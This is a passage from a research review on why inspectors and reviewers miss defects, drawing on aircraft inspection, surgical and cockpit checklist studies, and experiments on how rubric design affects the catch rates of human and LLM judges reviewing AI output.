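The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes an experiment that measured search and decision separately. Twelve working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days in a hangar run by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. They all worked from the same ten job cards, which are written work orders that set out the area to inspect and the kinds of damage to look for, sometimes with a drawing of a typical crack. Nine cards covered parts of a retired Boeing 737. The tenth covered panels built to imitate joints in the aircraft's skin, with cracks of known length growing out from under the rivets.

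The panels contained 117 cracks long enough to be visible. The best inspector reported 77 of them, the worst reported 22, and the average was just under half. The crack length at which an inspector had a 90% chance of detection ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 inches (4 to 9 mm) for 11 of the 12 inspectors, and was 0.91 inches (23 mm) for the twelfth. A typical inspection of the same kind of panel with an eddy-current probe, which senses cracks electrically, reaches 90% at about 0.10 inches (2.5 mm).

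The researchers then used video to classify each miss as a failure of search or a failure of decision. If an inspector moved past a cracked rivet without stopping, they counted the miss as a failure of search. If the inspector paused, moved the flashlight or their head for another view, and then went on without reporting a crack, they counted it as a failure of decision. The recordings were usable for 11 inspectors.

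| Inspector | Found | Judged a crack once found | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 5 | 48% | 100% | 48% |
| No. 7 | 53% | 100% | 53% |
| No. 1 | 69% | 73% | 51% |
| No. 2 | 49% | 44% | about 20% |
| Average of all 11 | 52% | 84% | 43% |

In the footage, Inspectors 5 and 7 reported every cracked rivet they stopped at and raised no false alarms, but they missed about half of the cracks because they didn't stop at those rivets. A better standard could not have helped them on this task. Across the group, about 85% of the misses were search failures. The pattern was similar among the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, who mostly missed defects because they never produced the evidence.

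The video method probably overstates the role of search somewhat. If an inspector looked straight at a crack but dismissed it without pausing, the researchers would have counted a search failure. A separate experiment with 24 aircraft maintenance workers also gives some evidence that search matters. On the same kind of panels, workers who did better on a test of peripheral vision detected more cracks, and earlier research had linked peripheral vision to success in search. But among the 12 inspectors, those with better peripheral vision did worse on one task inside the aircraft.

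A better standard would help when an inspector notices defects but dismisses them, as Inspector 2 did. On the artificial panels, this inspector stopped at about as many cracked rivets as the others but dismissed more than half of them. On the aircraft itself, the same person reported 34 of 64 flaws, which tied for the highest total. The FAA report suggests that the cracks in the panels did not look the way Inspector 2 expected. A photograph of one might have more than doubled this inspector's catch rate on the panels, to as much as 49%.

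Many of the cracks in the experiment were smaller than those that airlines and manufacturers rely on inspectors to see, so the results don't mean that half of all dangerous cracks go unnoticed. But inspectors also missed large flaws. On average, they didn't report 28% of the 13 flaws that the researchers classed as easy to see. All 12 inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches above the break. Some may not have seen it. At least one stopped looking on purpose because the whole frame would need repair anyway. Excluding the two flaws beside the broken frame lowers the unreported share to 21%.

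One job card included 98 small metal clips, 24 of them cracked, and each inspector found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips. Their results on the clips did not correlate significantly with their results on the panels. A single test of an inspector or a reviewer is therefore weak evidence of how they will do on different material.

### Using the job card

The inspectors used their job cards in different ways. Some glanced at the card before starting and didn't look at it again. Some kept it nearby and went through it at the end to confirm they had covered everything. Others read it closely at the aircraft, compared its drawings with the structure and returned to it throughout the job. The first group used the card for little more than identifying the area to inspect, while the last group also used it to focus on the places where cracks were likely.

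One card had a drawing of a typical crack, and the aircraft had a crack at exactly that spot, mostly hidden by other parts. Five of the 12 inspectors found it. One of the five, who often consulted the cards, said they looked more closely because of the drawing. Another inspector, who tended to put the card aside, declared a job finished so early that one of the researchers reacted with disbelief. The inspector reread the card, realised that part of the area was unchecked, went back and reported three more flaws.

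The FAA report attributes the seven misses partly to poor use of the card. The evidence is suggestive at best, since each group of card users was too small to compare statistically. With another card that pointed to a typical crack, 10 of the 12 inspectors found it, but that crack was easier to see. The cards also had faults. Some drawings showed the structure from an angle that was impossible in an assembled aircraft, so inspectors had to rotate the picture mentally and imagine the parts that blocked the view. When a card used two frames to mark the limits of an area, some inspectors examined both frames completely, some examined one side of each, and some skipped them.

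Wenner and Spencer's *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance* provides stronger evidence that instructions can help. They asked 42 inspectors to check six areas of a Boeing 737, using instructions that came in six versions with different numbers of specific checks. Inspectors whose instructions contained more of these checks consulted the instructions more often and found a larger share of a selected set of cracks. The improvement seems to have extended to defects the instructions didn't name. This qualifies the claim that a standard acts mainly on decision, because instructions that send inspectors to particular places can also improve search, and perhaps make them search more carefully in general.

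Directing attention to one place can also draw it away from others. In the FAA study, an inspector looked for a crack where experience suggested it had to be, fetched a magnifying glass to check, and missed a plainly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches higher. The researchers saw several more cases of this tunnel vision, but they judged that knowing an aircraft's usual trouble spots helped more than it hurt. Most of the inspectors who found one pair of cracks recognised the location as a known problem area.

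Hrymak and Codd (2021), in *Improving Visual Inspection Reliability in Aircraft Maintenance*, tried to change how people search without telling them anything new about what counts as a defect. Forty-eight aircraft technicians and apprentices made a pre-flight inspection with their usual method and paperwork. Another 52 first had 40 minutes of training in how to divide the aircraft into areas and scan each area in rows, from the top left corner, before moving to the next. Each aircraft had about 35 observable defects, including loose tools, missing split pins and other faults that the researchers had planted.

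The untrained group found 36% of the defects and the trained group 56%. After more practice and feedback, the trained group found about 70%. More than 90% of the untrained group said they had concentrated on the parts where they expected defects, which may explain why they missed so many elsewhere.

This is what the formula predicts if search is the weak stage, but the method also took much longer. The trained group averaged 49 minutes per inspection and the untrained group 26, and no untrained group had the extra time. The researchers assigned whole groups, not individuals, to each condition, and their feedback named the general areas where people had missed defects. The trained group also had a written list of areas in inspection order, which participants said was useful. The study therefore supports a written search aid as much as it supports the scanning pattern.

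### Inspectors of nuclear weapon parts

The aircraft inspectors had a large structure to search. When a part is small, deciding whether it is defective can be harder than searching it. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports a test in which 82 inspectors from the organisations that make and maintain American nuclear weapons checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of 80%, but also rejected 35% of the good ones.

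According to *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a presentation given while the experiment was under way, participants had to have inspected parts regularly for at least a year. Before the test, they trained until they reached 90% accuracy. The parts were small foil tabs, and some decisions required fine distinctions. For example, a fold in the foil was acceptable at one size but a defect at a larger size. In early results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some kinds of defect to 90% for others, so the overall catch rate hides large differences.

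The inspectors' catch rate was high in large part because they rejected items readily. An 85% catch rate with a 35% false alarm rate gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4. At the same sensitivity, a 5% false alarm rate would lower the catch rate to about 41%. This estimate is rough because it uses group averages and treats search and decision as one process. Even so, 85% is a poor guide to what reviewers would catch if they could not reject a third of all sound work.

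See's research also tested whether a second inspection would help if inspectors concentrated on the parts an earlier inspector had felt unsure about. The second inspection did not improve overall accuracy effectively or efficiently, perhaps because an inspector who doesn't notice a defect has no reason to feel unsure about that part. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were also confident in most attempts where they left a defect in the code.

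### From metal to text

An inspector can see a crack in a metal panel by looking at the right place from the right angle, but an error in text may not be visible in the text at all. In *Counting the Bandages*, the planted errors included figures from an earlier period and year-to-date totals in place of quarterly ones. These are real figures from company filings, so they look normal in a sentence about the latest quarter, and a reviewer can catch them only by checking the filing.

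For text, then, "finding" an error has to mean having evidence of it, not just reading the sentence. This definition affects how one classifies a miss. When the experts in *EduPanel* accepted the faulty explanation of meiosis, they failed at decision if watching the explanation counts as finding the error, but at search if finding it requires the relevant biology. The industrial figure of 50% can't simply be applied to text, because reviewers of text have an additional way to fail.

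People also overlook errors in text when everything they need is on the screen. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) studied professional translators who regularly grade machine translations. The graders saw the original and the translation together, and used a detailed written scheme to mark and classify the errors they found. Later, some of them received their own marks back, without being told whose they were, and could delete, change or add to them.

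When graders rechecked their own marks on English-to-German translations using the same written scheme, they deleted about 10 and added 41 for every 100 errors they had first marked. In Chinese-to-English translations, they deleted about 11 and added 30. On the first pass, they had therefore marked only about 69% and 75% of the errors they eventually settled on. The graders might have become readier to call something an error, but their revised marks also agreed better with those of other graders, which suggests that many of the additions were real errors. The second pass probably missed some errors too, so the true share found on the first pass may have been even lower.

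Familiarity may matter for reviewing text, as it did for Inspector 2. *AIRA* argues, though it doesn't measure catch rates, that ordinary code review is poorly suited to the hidden failures in AI-written code because human programmers produce them less often and in different forms. A reviewer who expects bad code to crash could see nothing wrong with code that hides its own errors.

Omissions are the errors least like a crack in a panel, because the reader has nothing to look at. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions of information. Human reviewers may behave differently, since the physicians who checked drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often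 as other errors. A rubric item that names the required content, such as when the patient should seek urgent care, prompts the reader to check for it, so a written standard can improve search as well as decision for omissions of this kind.

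## What have trials of checklists found?

Some checklists remind trained people of steps they already know, such as setting an aircraft's flaps before take-off. Others are meant to help people find faults that nobody has located yet, as aircraft inspectors and reviewers of AI output must do. Checklists have the best record as reminders, though results vary with how people use them. There is less evidence that they help people find unknown faults, and the results there depend on what the list gets people to do.

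### Surgical checklists

The most famous result in favour of checklists comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They hoped it would improve communication within surgical teams and make care more consistent. MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths* reports that the study covered more than 7,600 patients. Complications and deaths fell sharply after the hospitals introduced the checklist.

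Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, then studied checklists across a whole province, where a policy had encouraged every hospital to adopt one. The researchers asked the hospitals when they had adopted their checklists and used administrative health records to compare patients before and after. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study covered 101 hospitals for three months before adoption and three months after. The complication rates in the table, and the death rates for the eight hospitals, come from Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

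| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Size | more than 7,600 patients | more than 100,000 procedures in each period |
| Complications | 11% before, 7% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, no significant change |

Complications fell by four per 10,000 operations in Ontario, compared with four per 100 in the eight hospitals. The two complication rates aren't directly comparable, because administrative records may leave out some complications, but deaths are harder to overlook. Ontario's death rate was lower to begin with, at 0.71%, or about 710 deaths per 100,000 operations, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. That can't fully explain the result, because the same proportional fall as in the eight hospitals would have prevented about 330 of those deaths,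 far too many to go undetected by chance. A fall of a tenth could have gone undetected, so the Ontario study doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

The hospitals may also have used their checklists differently. The eight hospitals had joined an organised programme, while many of those in Ontario were responding to a policy. In an editorial covered by The Hospitalist in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the hospitals' own reports of full compliance. Three months is also a short time for surgical teams to change their habits. Longwoods, a Canadian health-care publisher, carried a response from critics of the study's methods and conclusions. One of them had helped introduce the checklist in every Canadian province, which gave them close knowledge of the rollout but also a stake in its success.

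The 2009 study has weaknesses too. It compared patients before and after the change, so any other improvement at those hospitals would make the checklist look more effective. Patient Safety Solutions notes that outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item, and describes a debate over whether the checklist or an accompanying change of culture was responsible. If part of the benefit came from getting the team to stop and talk, a hospital could adopt the form and get little of that benefit. That would explain why the two studies' results differ, but neither tested it. Both also judged the checklist mainly by patient outcomes, which depend on much besides whether anyone noticed a missed step.

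### Losing the place in a cockpit checklist

For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) rode in the cockpit on 72 flights and watched 42 crews at an American airline use checklists, without telling the crews what they were studying. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and collected reports of accidents and incidents. They did not publish a count of each kind of error, so their study is better evidence of how checklists fail than of how often they fail.

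In the observed procedure, one pilot reads out an item, such as the flaps, and the other looks at the control and replies with its setting. The first pilot is supposed to look too, so that two people check each setting.

Interruptions can cause people to miss items on a checklist. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet. The main wing tanks were empty, although the centre tank held enough fuel to finish the flight. The climb checklist included switching on the centre tank's pumps. During take-off, a knob had come off the autopilot and distracted both pilots, and the captain then called for the climb checklist out of its normal order. The first officer started it, planning to pause partway through until the captain asked for the flaps to be retracted. That request and a radio call both came in the middle of the list. The first officer later wrote that the pump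 switches may have been left off at that point. The engines restarted at 12,200 feet, and the crew diverted to Las Vegas.

A paper card doesn't mark where the pilot stopped, so the pilot has to remember the place while dealing with the interruption. Several airlines told pilots to call out "hold" and the name of the item, but most of the pilots interviewed said they very rarely did. A checklist can also distract crews from other work, as happened in 22 of the 169 reports of distraction from airline crews in an earlier analysis.

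Leaving room for ticks should help people keep their place. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from Swain and Guttman's work on human error in nuclear power plants. The estimated chance of an error is one in 100 per item on a list without room for ticks, and three in 1,000 per item on a list with it. If errors on different items are independent, a person working through 30 items has a 26% chance of making at least one error without ticks and a 9% chance with them. The estimates come from a different industry and not from a trial, but they suggest how quickly small risks add up on a long list.

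### Answering without looking

Some pilots hardly used the card. At night, they took it out but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card without taking it out of its slot and recited the items from memory. One flight engineer did this for an entire trip, with the card stuck in a crack at the edge of the instrument panel.

Pilots also replied as soon as they heard an item, without checking the control. Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed shortly after lifting off from Dallas–Fort Worth. On its cockpit recording, the second officer read out the item for the flaps, and less than a second later the first officer gave the expected reply, "fifteen fifteen green light", although the crew had not extended the flaps.

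Pilots can misread a control even when they look at it. Many of the pilots interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as being in the right one, and replied that it was set correctly. Degani and Wiener attribute this to expectation. A pilot who has found the flap handle in the correct slot on hundreds of flights expects to find it there again, and a quick glance may not correct that expectation, especially when the pilot is tired or in a hurry.

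Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots reply with the actual reading wherever possible, for example "altimeters 30.10" instead of "checked" or "set". They quote a pilot who replied "checked and set" before take-off while the instruments still showed the landing speeds. A specific reply is harder to give without looking, but the Delta reply was specific too, and a pilot who gives the same answer before every take-off can learn it by heart. A reading that changes from flight to flight, such as the altimeter setting, is better evidence that somebody looked. Similarly, a form for checking AI-drafted replies could require the clinician to type in the patient's current blood thinner, since anyone can tick "medications checked" without opening the medication list.

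### Signing for work from memory

Amy Pearl and Colin Drury found that aircraft mechanics treat checklists in much the same way, in a chapter of Shepherd's *Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (1996). They filmed and interviewed airline mechanics doing routine checks, which typically involve a list of 20 to 100 short tasks. Most did one kind of check 15 times a month and had been doing such checks at the same base for nine years on average, so at that rate a mechanic would have done it about 1,600 times.

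The mechanics rarely looked at the list while they worked. Many thought of it as a guide for beginners, and they tended to sign off all the tasks together at the end of the check. The list was also awkward to use because a mechanic had to carry a full-sized sheet of paper around an aircraft while kneeling or reaching into panels, often outdoors in wind, rain or snow.

The order of the tasks gave mechanics another reason to ignore the checklist. It grouped tasks by function, so a mechanic following it would inspect the tyres on every wheel and then go round again to measure the pressures. Mechanics instead did all the work at one wheel before moving to the next. When Pearl and Drury asked mechanics to put the tasks of one check in the order they normally followed, none of them gave the order on the list. Some signatures also covered work in more than one place. One covered the tyres on both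 the left and right main landing gear, so a mechanic could sign after inspecting one side and forget the other.

Signing at the end defeats much of the purpose of signing, because a mechanic who has done a task hundreds of times may sincerely remember doing it even when an interruption prevented it this time. Pearl and Drury quote confidential reports from across the industry, including two about jobs that were signed for but not done, which an audit of the paperwork would have missed. In one, a government inspector pointed out that a mechanic had signed for checking the fuel tanks for water without doing it. The mechanic had been in a hurry and, in two years on those aircraft, had never heard of anyone finding water in the tanks. In the other, a mechanic reported that a colleague had "pencil-whipped" the lubrication of the flaps, or signed for it without doing it. Nobody could have lubricated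 the flaps that night because they had not been extended.

Some people miss checks by honest mistake, but others come to treat signing the form as the job. *A Review and Reappraisal of Task Guidance* (Ockerman and Pritchett, 2000) cites research on workers who regarded written procedures as a system "designed essentially to protect the company in the event of an accident". Someone who believes that has little reason to do more than fill in the boxes. People who skip checks seldom learn from experience to stop, because most of the skipped checks would have found nothing wrong. *Model of safety inspection* (Woodcock, 2014) also identified a lack of feedback on performance as a central feature of safety inspection. It drew on a study of amusement ride inspectors and a survey that included two other fields.

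Pearl and Drury describe the mechanics' work as extremely reliable, and the mechanics often checked more than the list required. Inspectors at other airlines did use their written instructions for larger, rarer checks. But in routine checks, the list contributed little to the mechanics' reliability, and a signature on it was weak evidence that anyone had inspected the item.

### Matching the list to the work

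If people abandon lists that don't fit the job, they should use a better-fitting list more. Pearl and Drury put the same tasks on pocket-sized cards, one for each area of the aircraft, held on a ring so that mechanics could choose their own order. They filmed only one mechanic using the cards, so the evidence is a single case. He followed his chosen order almost exactly. When he thought he had finished the outside of the aircraft, he looked at the cards and found that he had forgotten to check the sump of the fuel tank, where water collects.

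Seventeen mechanics who saw a demonstration of the new cards rated them about the same as the old list, except that they expected to follow the order of the cards more often. Many of them had not used the cards on a real check. Pearl and Drury had planned an experiment on the grouping of tasks and the number of signatures, but they ran a field study instead, partly because the airline asked them to, so they did not measure whether the cards reduced errors.

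Larock and Drury later ran an experiment of this kind, which Drury and Dempsey describe. Engineering students carried out a simulated aircraft inspection eight times, each on a different day, using a list of 108 items. Some lists followed the layout of the aircraft, and others grouped the items by function. Some students signed for each item separately, and others signed for 37 groups of related items, or about three items per signature.

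Students were faster and more accurate when the list followed the layout of the aircraft. They made the fewest errors in task order when that list required 37 signatures rather than almost three times as many. As the days passed, the students tended to work around the aircraft in order of location whichever list they had, as the mechanics did.

This result is consistent with the nuclear estimates, in which a place to tick made errors less likely. Those estimates compare lists that have ticks with lists that have none, while Larock and Drury compared one tick per item with one tick per group. A tick is most useful when it marks the end of a natural piece of work. The person has to keep stopping to fill in the form if ticks come more often, and can sign too early if one tick covers work in several places, as the single signature for the tyres did.

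Other experiments favour well-designed lists. In a study of circuit board inspection that Drury and Dempsey cite, a logically ordered checklist gave better results than a randomly ordered one. In a follow-up to Larock and Drury's experiment, students repeated the task over six days with the best design, either on paper or in one of three computer versions, and all three computer versions led to faster and more accurate work than paper. Ockerman and Pritchett describe a study in which people working on military jets performed better with instructions on a wearable computer because they followed them more closely. Those instructions were thorough and suited to the job.

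Drury and Dempsey conclude that checklists are a powerful tool but need careful design, which they see little sign of outside aviation. The experiments are better evidence that design matters than that checklists are powerful, because they mostly compare one list with another, not with having no list. The students were also repeating one simulated task, while people who check real aircraft have far more experience and far more interruptions.

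For a reviewer of AI output, the nearest equivalent of a functional order is a list that covers accuracy, completeness, safety and tone in turn. A reviewer who followed it would read the same draft four times. A list that followed the order of the work would group the checks that use the patient's medication list, then those that use the latest test results. The evidence comes from aircraft and circuit boards, so it is unclear whether this would help with text, but reviewers seem likely to abandon a list that requires four readings, as the mechanics did.

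### Lists and unknown faults

Ockerman and Pritchett point out that an inspection checklist can't be complete in the way that instructions for assembling a machine can, because nobody can list every fault that might be present. The checklist names the most important things to check and relies on the inspector to notice anything else. An inspector can therefore tick every item and still fail by missing an obvious fault that isn't on the list.

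Ockerman and Pritchett (1998), in *Preliminary investigation of wearable computers for task guidance in aircraft inspection*, tested how pilots use a checklist when they inspect a light aircraft before a flight. A third of the pilots worked from memory, as private pilots commonly do. The others wore a computer that took them through the manufacturer's checklist, which left out some features worth examining. These pilots checked little or nothing beyond the listed items. Nine of the ten who wore the computer said they had inspected the aircraft differently from usual, and one remarked that following the system was easier than thinking about the normal routine.

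The study included so few pilots that it found few statistically significant differences, and it can't show that the list made them miss more faults overall. The list may have reminded them of items they would otherwise have forgotten. But the study does suggest that a partial list can narrow a search as well as guide it. In Wenner and Spencer's experiment, by contrast, more specific instructions seem to have helped aircraft inspectors find even defects that the instructions didn't name. But those inspectors examined aircraft for a living, and all of them had written instructions, while some of the pilots worked from memory. Perhaps specific checks lead experienced inspectors to look harder at everything nearby, while less experienced people are more likely to check only what is listed.

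How a list appears on the screen may contribute to the problem. A small display can show only a few steps at once, which makes it hard to see how each fits into the whole inspection. A follow-up experiment, *Improving performance on procedural tasks through presentation of locational procedure context* (2004), showed pilots where each step belonged in the procedure. Their inspections improved on one measure but not on another. Using paper instead of a computer seemed to make no difference, which suggests that the computer itself didn't cause the narrow searching.

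People appear to miss more when part of a checklist is filled in for them. Ockerman and Pritchett describe experiments with cockpit checklists that sensed the state of the aircraft. Some versions recommended that the pilot mark an item as satisfactory, and more automated ones marked it themselves. The designers meant this as a second check, but crews tended to depend on the system and stop checking for themselves. The more the system did for them, the more likely they were to miss something important. The online raters who worked through Gemini's mostly completed subtasks were in a similar position.

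Following a checklist faithfully also helps only if the checklist is right. Ockerman and Pritchett cite a review of almost 700 incidents in the nuclear industry that implicated faulty procedures in 69% of them. The review left out procedures that worked, so the figure is not the share of all procedures that are faulty. But in many of the incidents, stricter compliance would not have been enough to prevent the problem.

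In 1967, long before researchers ran such trials, Easterby made similar criticisms of the checklists that designers used to assess whether equipment suited its human operators. As Drury and Dempsey recount, Easterby found that these lists often asked vague questions, rested on unstated assumptions and lacked quantitative detail. Simple yes-or-no questions could also discourage designers from thinking about how the whole system worked. Easterby quoted Miller's complaint about people who expect that "formats can be filled in by dunces and lead to inspired insights". Easterby considered checklists well suited to operators who had to follow a series of steps, but objected to using them as a substitute for analysis. The same objection applies to a rubric item like "the reply contains no unsafe advice", because a reviewer can answer it only by doing the analysis that the item leaves out.

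A checklist can help more if it contains information that the inspector lacks. Ockerman and Pritchett cite a 1971 experiment by Sheehan and Drury in which electronics inspectors performed better after learning which faults were likely in the components they were about to inspect, based on how the components had been made. A reviewer of AI-drafted replies to patients might similarly benefit from knowing that a particular system tends to leave out advice on when to seek urgent care. This information would need updating whenever the system changed, because a new version may make different mistakes.

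Software engineers have replaced the list of questions with a task. Development teams often inspect requirements and designs with a checklist or no set method, but in *scenario-based reading*, each reader follows a procedure for finding a particular class of fault. In one version, readers take on different roles. A reader acting as a tester, for example, writes test cases from the document and discovers that a requirement is ambiguous when it doesn't determine the right answer. Experiments have generally found that teams catch more defects with such techniques than with a checklist or no set method. Some of the advantage may come from giving readers different jobs, so that they don't all find the same faults. But the technique also makes readers produce evidence, which most of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to do when they missed a defect.

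## How does the design of a rubric change what reviewers catch?

Rubrics can differ in which faults they cover, how precisely they describe them, how many items they have, and how the reviewer turns the answers into a verdict. Each choice can change the catch rate, the false alarm rate or both. Most recent experiments on these choices used LLM judges, which are language models that check outputs in place of people. Researchers can easily rerun a model with one thing changed at a time. But a model can also reread a whole document for every item without tiring, and people may not share its weaknesses. Results from LLM judges can therefore help researchers decide what to test on people, but they are weak evidence of how people behave.

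### Items that don't fit the task

The clearest result with human reviewers concerns rubrics that contain the wrong items. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers in which people had already judged one answer to be better. The set favours pairs that are hard to judge, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators who had not seen the answers wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each instruction. Two people then judged 100 of the pairs with these rubrics and with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

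One pair of rubrics in the collection shows how a rubric can mislead a careful grader. A user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. Under the human-written rubric, a good answer pointed out that the rate was missing and asked for it. The model-written rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so an answer that invented a 3% rate passed, and one that asked for the rate failed.

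The people in this study chose between two answers, which is easier than noticing an error in a single answer. They also never judged the pairs without a rubric, so the study can't show whether Gemini's rubrics made them worse or merely failed to help. Zhang and colleagues did test LLM judges without a rubric. Six of the seven models gained less than seven percentage points from rubrics they had written themselves, while human-written rubrics added a further 22 to 28 points for all seven. The human-written rubrics may have had an advantage because their writers and the people who chose the better answers probably had similar ideas about what makes an answer good.

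The model-written rubrics were often long but covered the wrong things. Across five ways of generating them, 54% to 76% of the items matched nothing in the human-written rubric, and the rubrics left out about half or more of what the human annotators considered essential.

### How many items?

Each item added to a rubric gives the reviewer another chance to notice a fault, but also to reject sound work. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured both effects in an LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It judged 160 AI-written answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators have marked statements that the source text doesn't support. Half of them contained such a statement. The rubric items were general checks for faithfulness to the source, and a text passed only if the judge answered yes to every item.

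| Rubric | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers passed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the judge just gave a verdict | 88.1% | 80.6% | 2.0 |
| 3 items | 92.5% | 77.5% | 2.2 |
| 6 items | 96.2% | 55.6% | 1.9 |
| 10 items | 95.0% | 41.2% | 1.4 |

The last column gives sensitivity (d′), calculated from the two rates. For example, without a rubric the false alarm rate is 19.4%, so d′ is z(0.881) − z(0.194), or 1.18 + 0.86. With ten items, the judge caught seven percentage points more of the faulty answers but rejected well over half of the sound ones. It had become much more likely to reject any answer, and worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones. Anyone looking only at the catch rate would have concluded that the rubric worked. The small rise in d′ with three items could easily be chance.

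The rule that every item must pass caused part of the damage. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of sound answers, and these mistakes are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of sound answers pass, even though no item would look faulty on its own. Some of the items were also bad. One prohibited conclusions and inferences beyond what the source directly supported, and it failed 21 or 22 of the 40 sound answers to questions, depending on the run. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference, and the human annotators had accepted such inferences.

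Longer rubrics don't always have this drawback. In another task, an AI system inspected a simulated cloud computing account and reported its security problems, and the researchers planted flaws in some of the reports. The LLM judge caught 52% of the flawed reports with two hand-written items, 74% with four and 100% with six, and passed 96% of the sound reports each time. With twelve model-written items, it also caught every flawed report but passed only 4% of the sound ones. Most of the model-written items that failed sound reports required things the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the problem. The 100% catch rate overstates how well the six items work, because the person who wrote them knew what the researchers had planted. Even so, the comparison suggests that an extra item is worth adding if it covers a fault the others miss and seldom fails sound work.

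Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) varied the length of checklists in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*. They gave eight older LLM judges several versions, including checklists with half or one and a half times the usual number of items, and compared the judges' verdicts with human ones. No version was consistently best. On one of their two sets of material, six of the eight models did worst with no checklist, so checklists often helped somewhat.

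### General and specific wording

A rubric item can cover a whole category of errors, as in "the reply contains no unsafe advice," or describe exactly what to look for, as in "the reply doesn't recommend ibuprofen to a patient on a blood thinner." Experiments on visual search suggest that people are much better at finding things that match an exact description.

Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, wanted to understand why radiologists looking for pneumonia sometimes miss a clear sign of cancer. They had 12 people without medical training memorise three specific pictures, such as a particular rabbit or truck, and three categories, such as furniture and plants. The participants then searched groups of photographs for anything on their list. They missed 9% of the specific targets and 27% of the category targets. When category targets were less common than specific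 ones, they missed 5% of the specific targets and 37.5% of the category targets.

Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people learn how long to search from the targets they find, so people who mostly find easy targets get used to stopping before they would have found the harder ones. The same could happen with a rubric that has nine narrow items and a tenth for "any other problem". A reviewer who can settle the first nine quickly may not give the tenth the much longer search it needs. But the experiment used photographs and didn't require anyone to understand a text.

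Furuhashi and colleagues compared general and specific wording in checklists for LLM judges. A general item might be "Is the response correct?" and a specific one "Does the response give the height of Mount Everest as 8,849 metres?" Specific items worked best for some models but not for others. Somebody also has to know the right answer to write a specific item, and it can't be reused for other questions as a general item can.

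### An answer for every item

*Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) used the same kind of search task to test whether reminders, two separate questions, or a full checklist would reduce these misses.

| What participants did | General targets missed |
|---|---|
| Gave one answer for the whole display | about 30% |
| The same, with regular reminders of what the general targets looked like | no detectable improvement |
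| Answered one question about particular targets, then one about general targets | 35% |
| Answered yes or no for each of the six targets | about 18% |

In the reminder displays, a red box surrounded one object, and participants had to say whether it was a target. They recognised 98% of the general targets in these boxes, so they remembered what to look for and could judge it easily. They missed general targets because they didn't pick them out during the search, much like the aircraft inspectors who moved past cracked rivets without stopping.

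The second question probably failed because people didn't search again when they reached it. They spent a little over two seconds on the first question and about one second on the second, and when they found a general target, they had usually noticed it already. A rubric with separate items for accuracy and completeness might have the same problem if the reviewer reads the text once and answers the second item from memory.

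Participants did better when they answered for each target separately, but the checklist may not be the only reason. They took about 8.5 seconds per display, much longer than in the other experiments, and the extra time alone might have helped them. General targets also appeared in 18% of the displays instead of 10%, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The experiments also compared small groups of different people. Nartker and colleagues doubt that radiologists would accept a form with a separate answer for every possible abnormality, because the list would be very long. Even with the checklist, participants missed nearly one in five objects that they could easily identify.

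### Open and closed questions

An open question such as "Is anything missing?" requires the reader to work out what could be missing before answering, while a closed question such as "Does the note record the patient's penicillin allergy?" names the fact to check. The difference matters a great deal for LLM judges. Fox and colleagues tried several ways to improve judges that could barely distinguish a clinical note with a missing fact from a complete one. The table shows the results for judges given one note at a time, as they would be in real use.

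| How the LLM judge worked | Notes with an omission caught | Complete notes wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict on accuracy | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.04 |
| Gave a verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.2 |
| Checked each fact separately, flagged the note if a critical one was absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Listed the facts and checked each one, all in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

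Telling the judge to look for missing information as well as false statements quadrupled the catch rate, but false alarms rose almost as much, mainly because the judge had become more likely to flag any note. Closed checks made the judge better at telling flawed notes from sound ones. In the third method, a model first listed the important facts from the consultation transcript without seeing the note. A second step removed poorly supported facts and graded the rest by severity. The judge then decided whether each fact was present in the note. In the fourth method, one model did something similar within a single longer answer.

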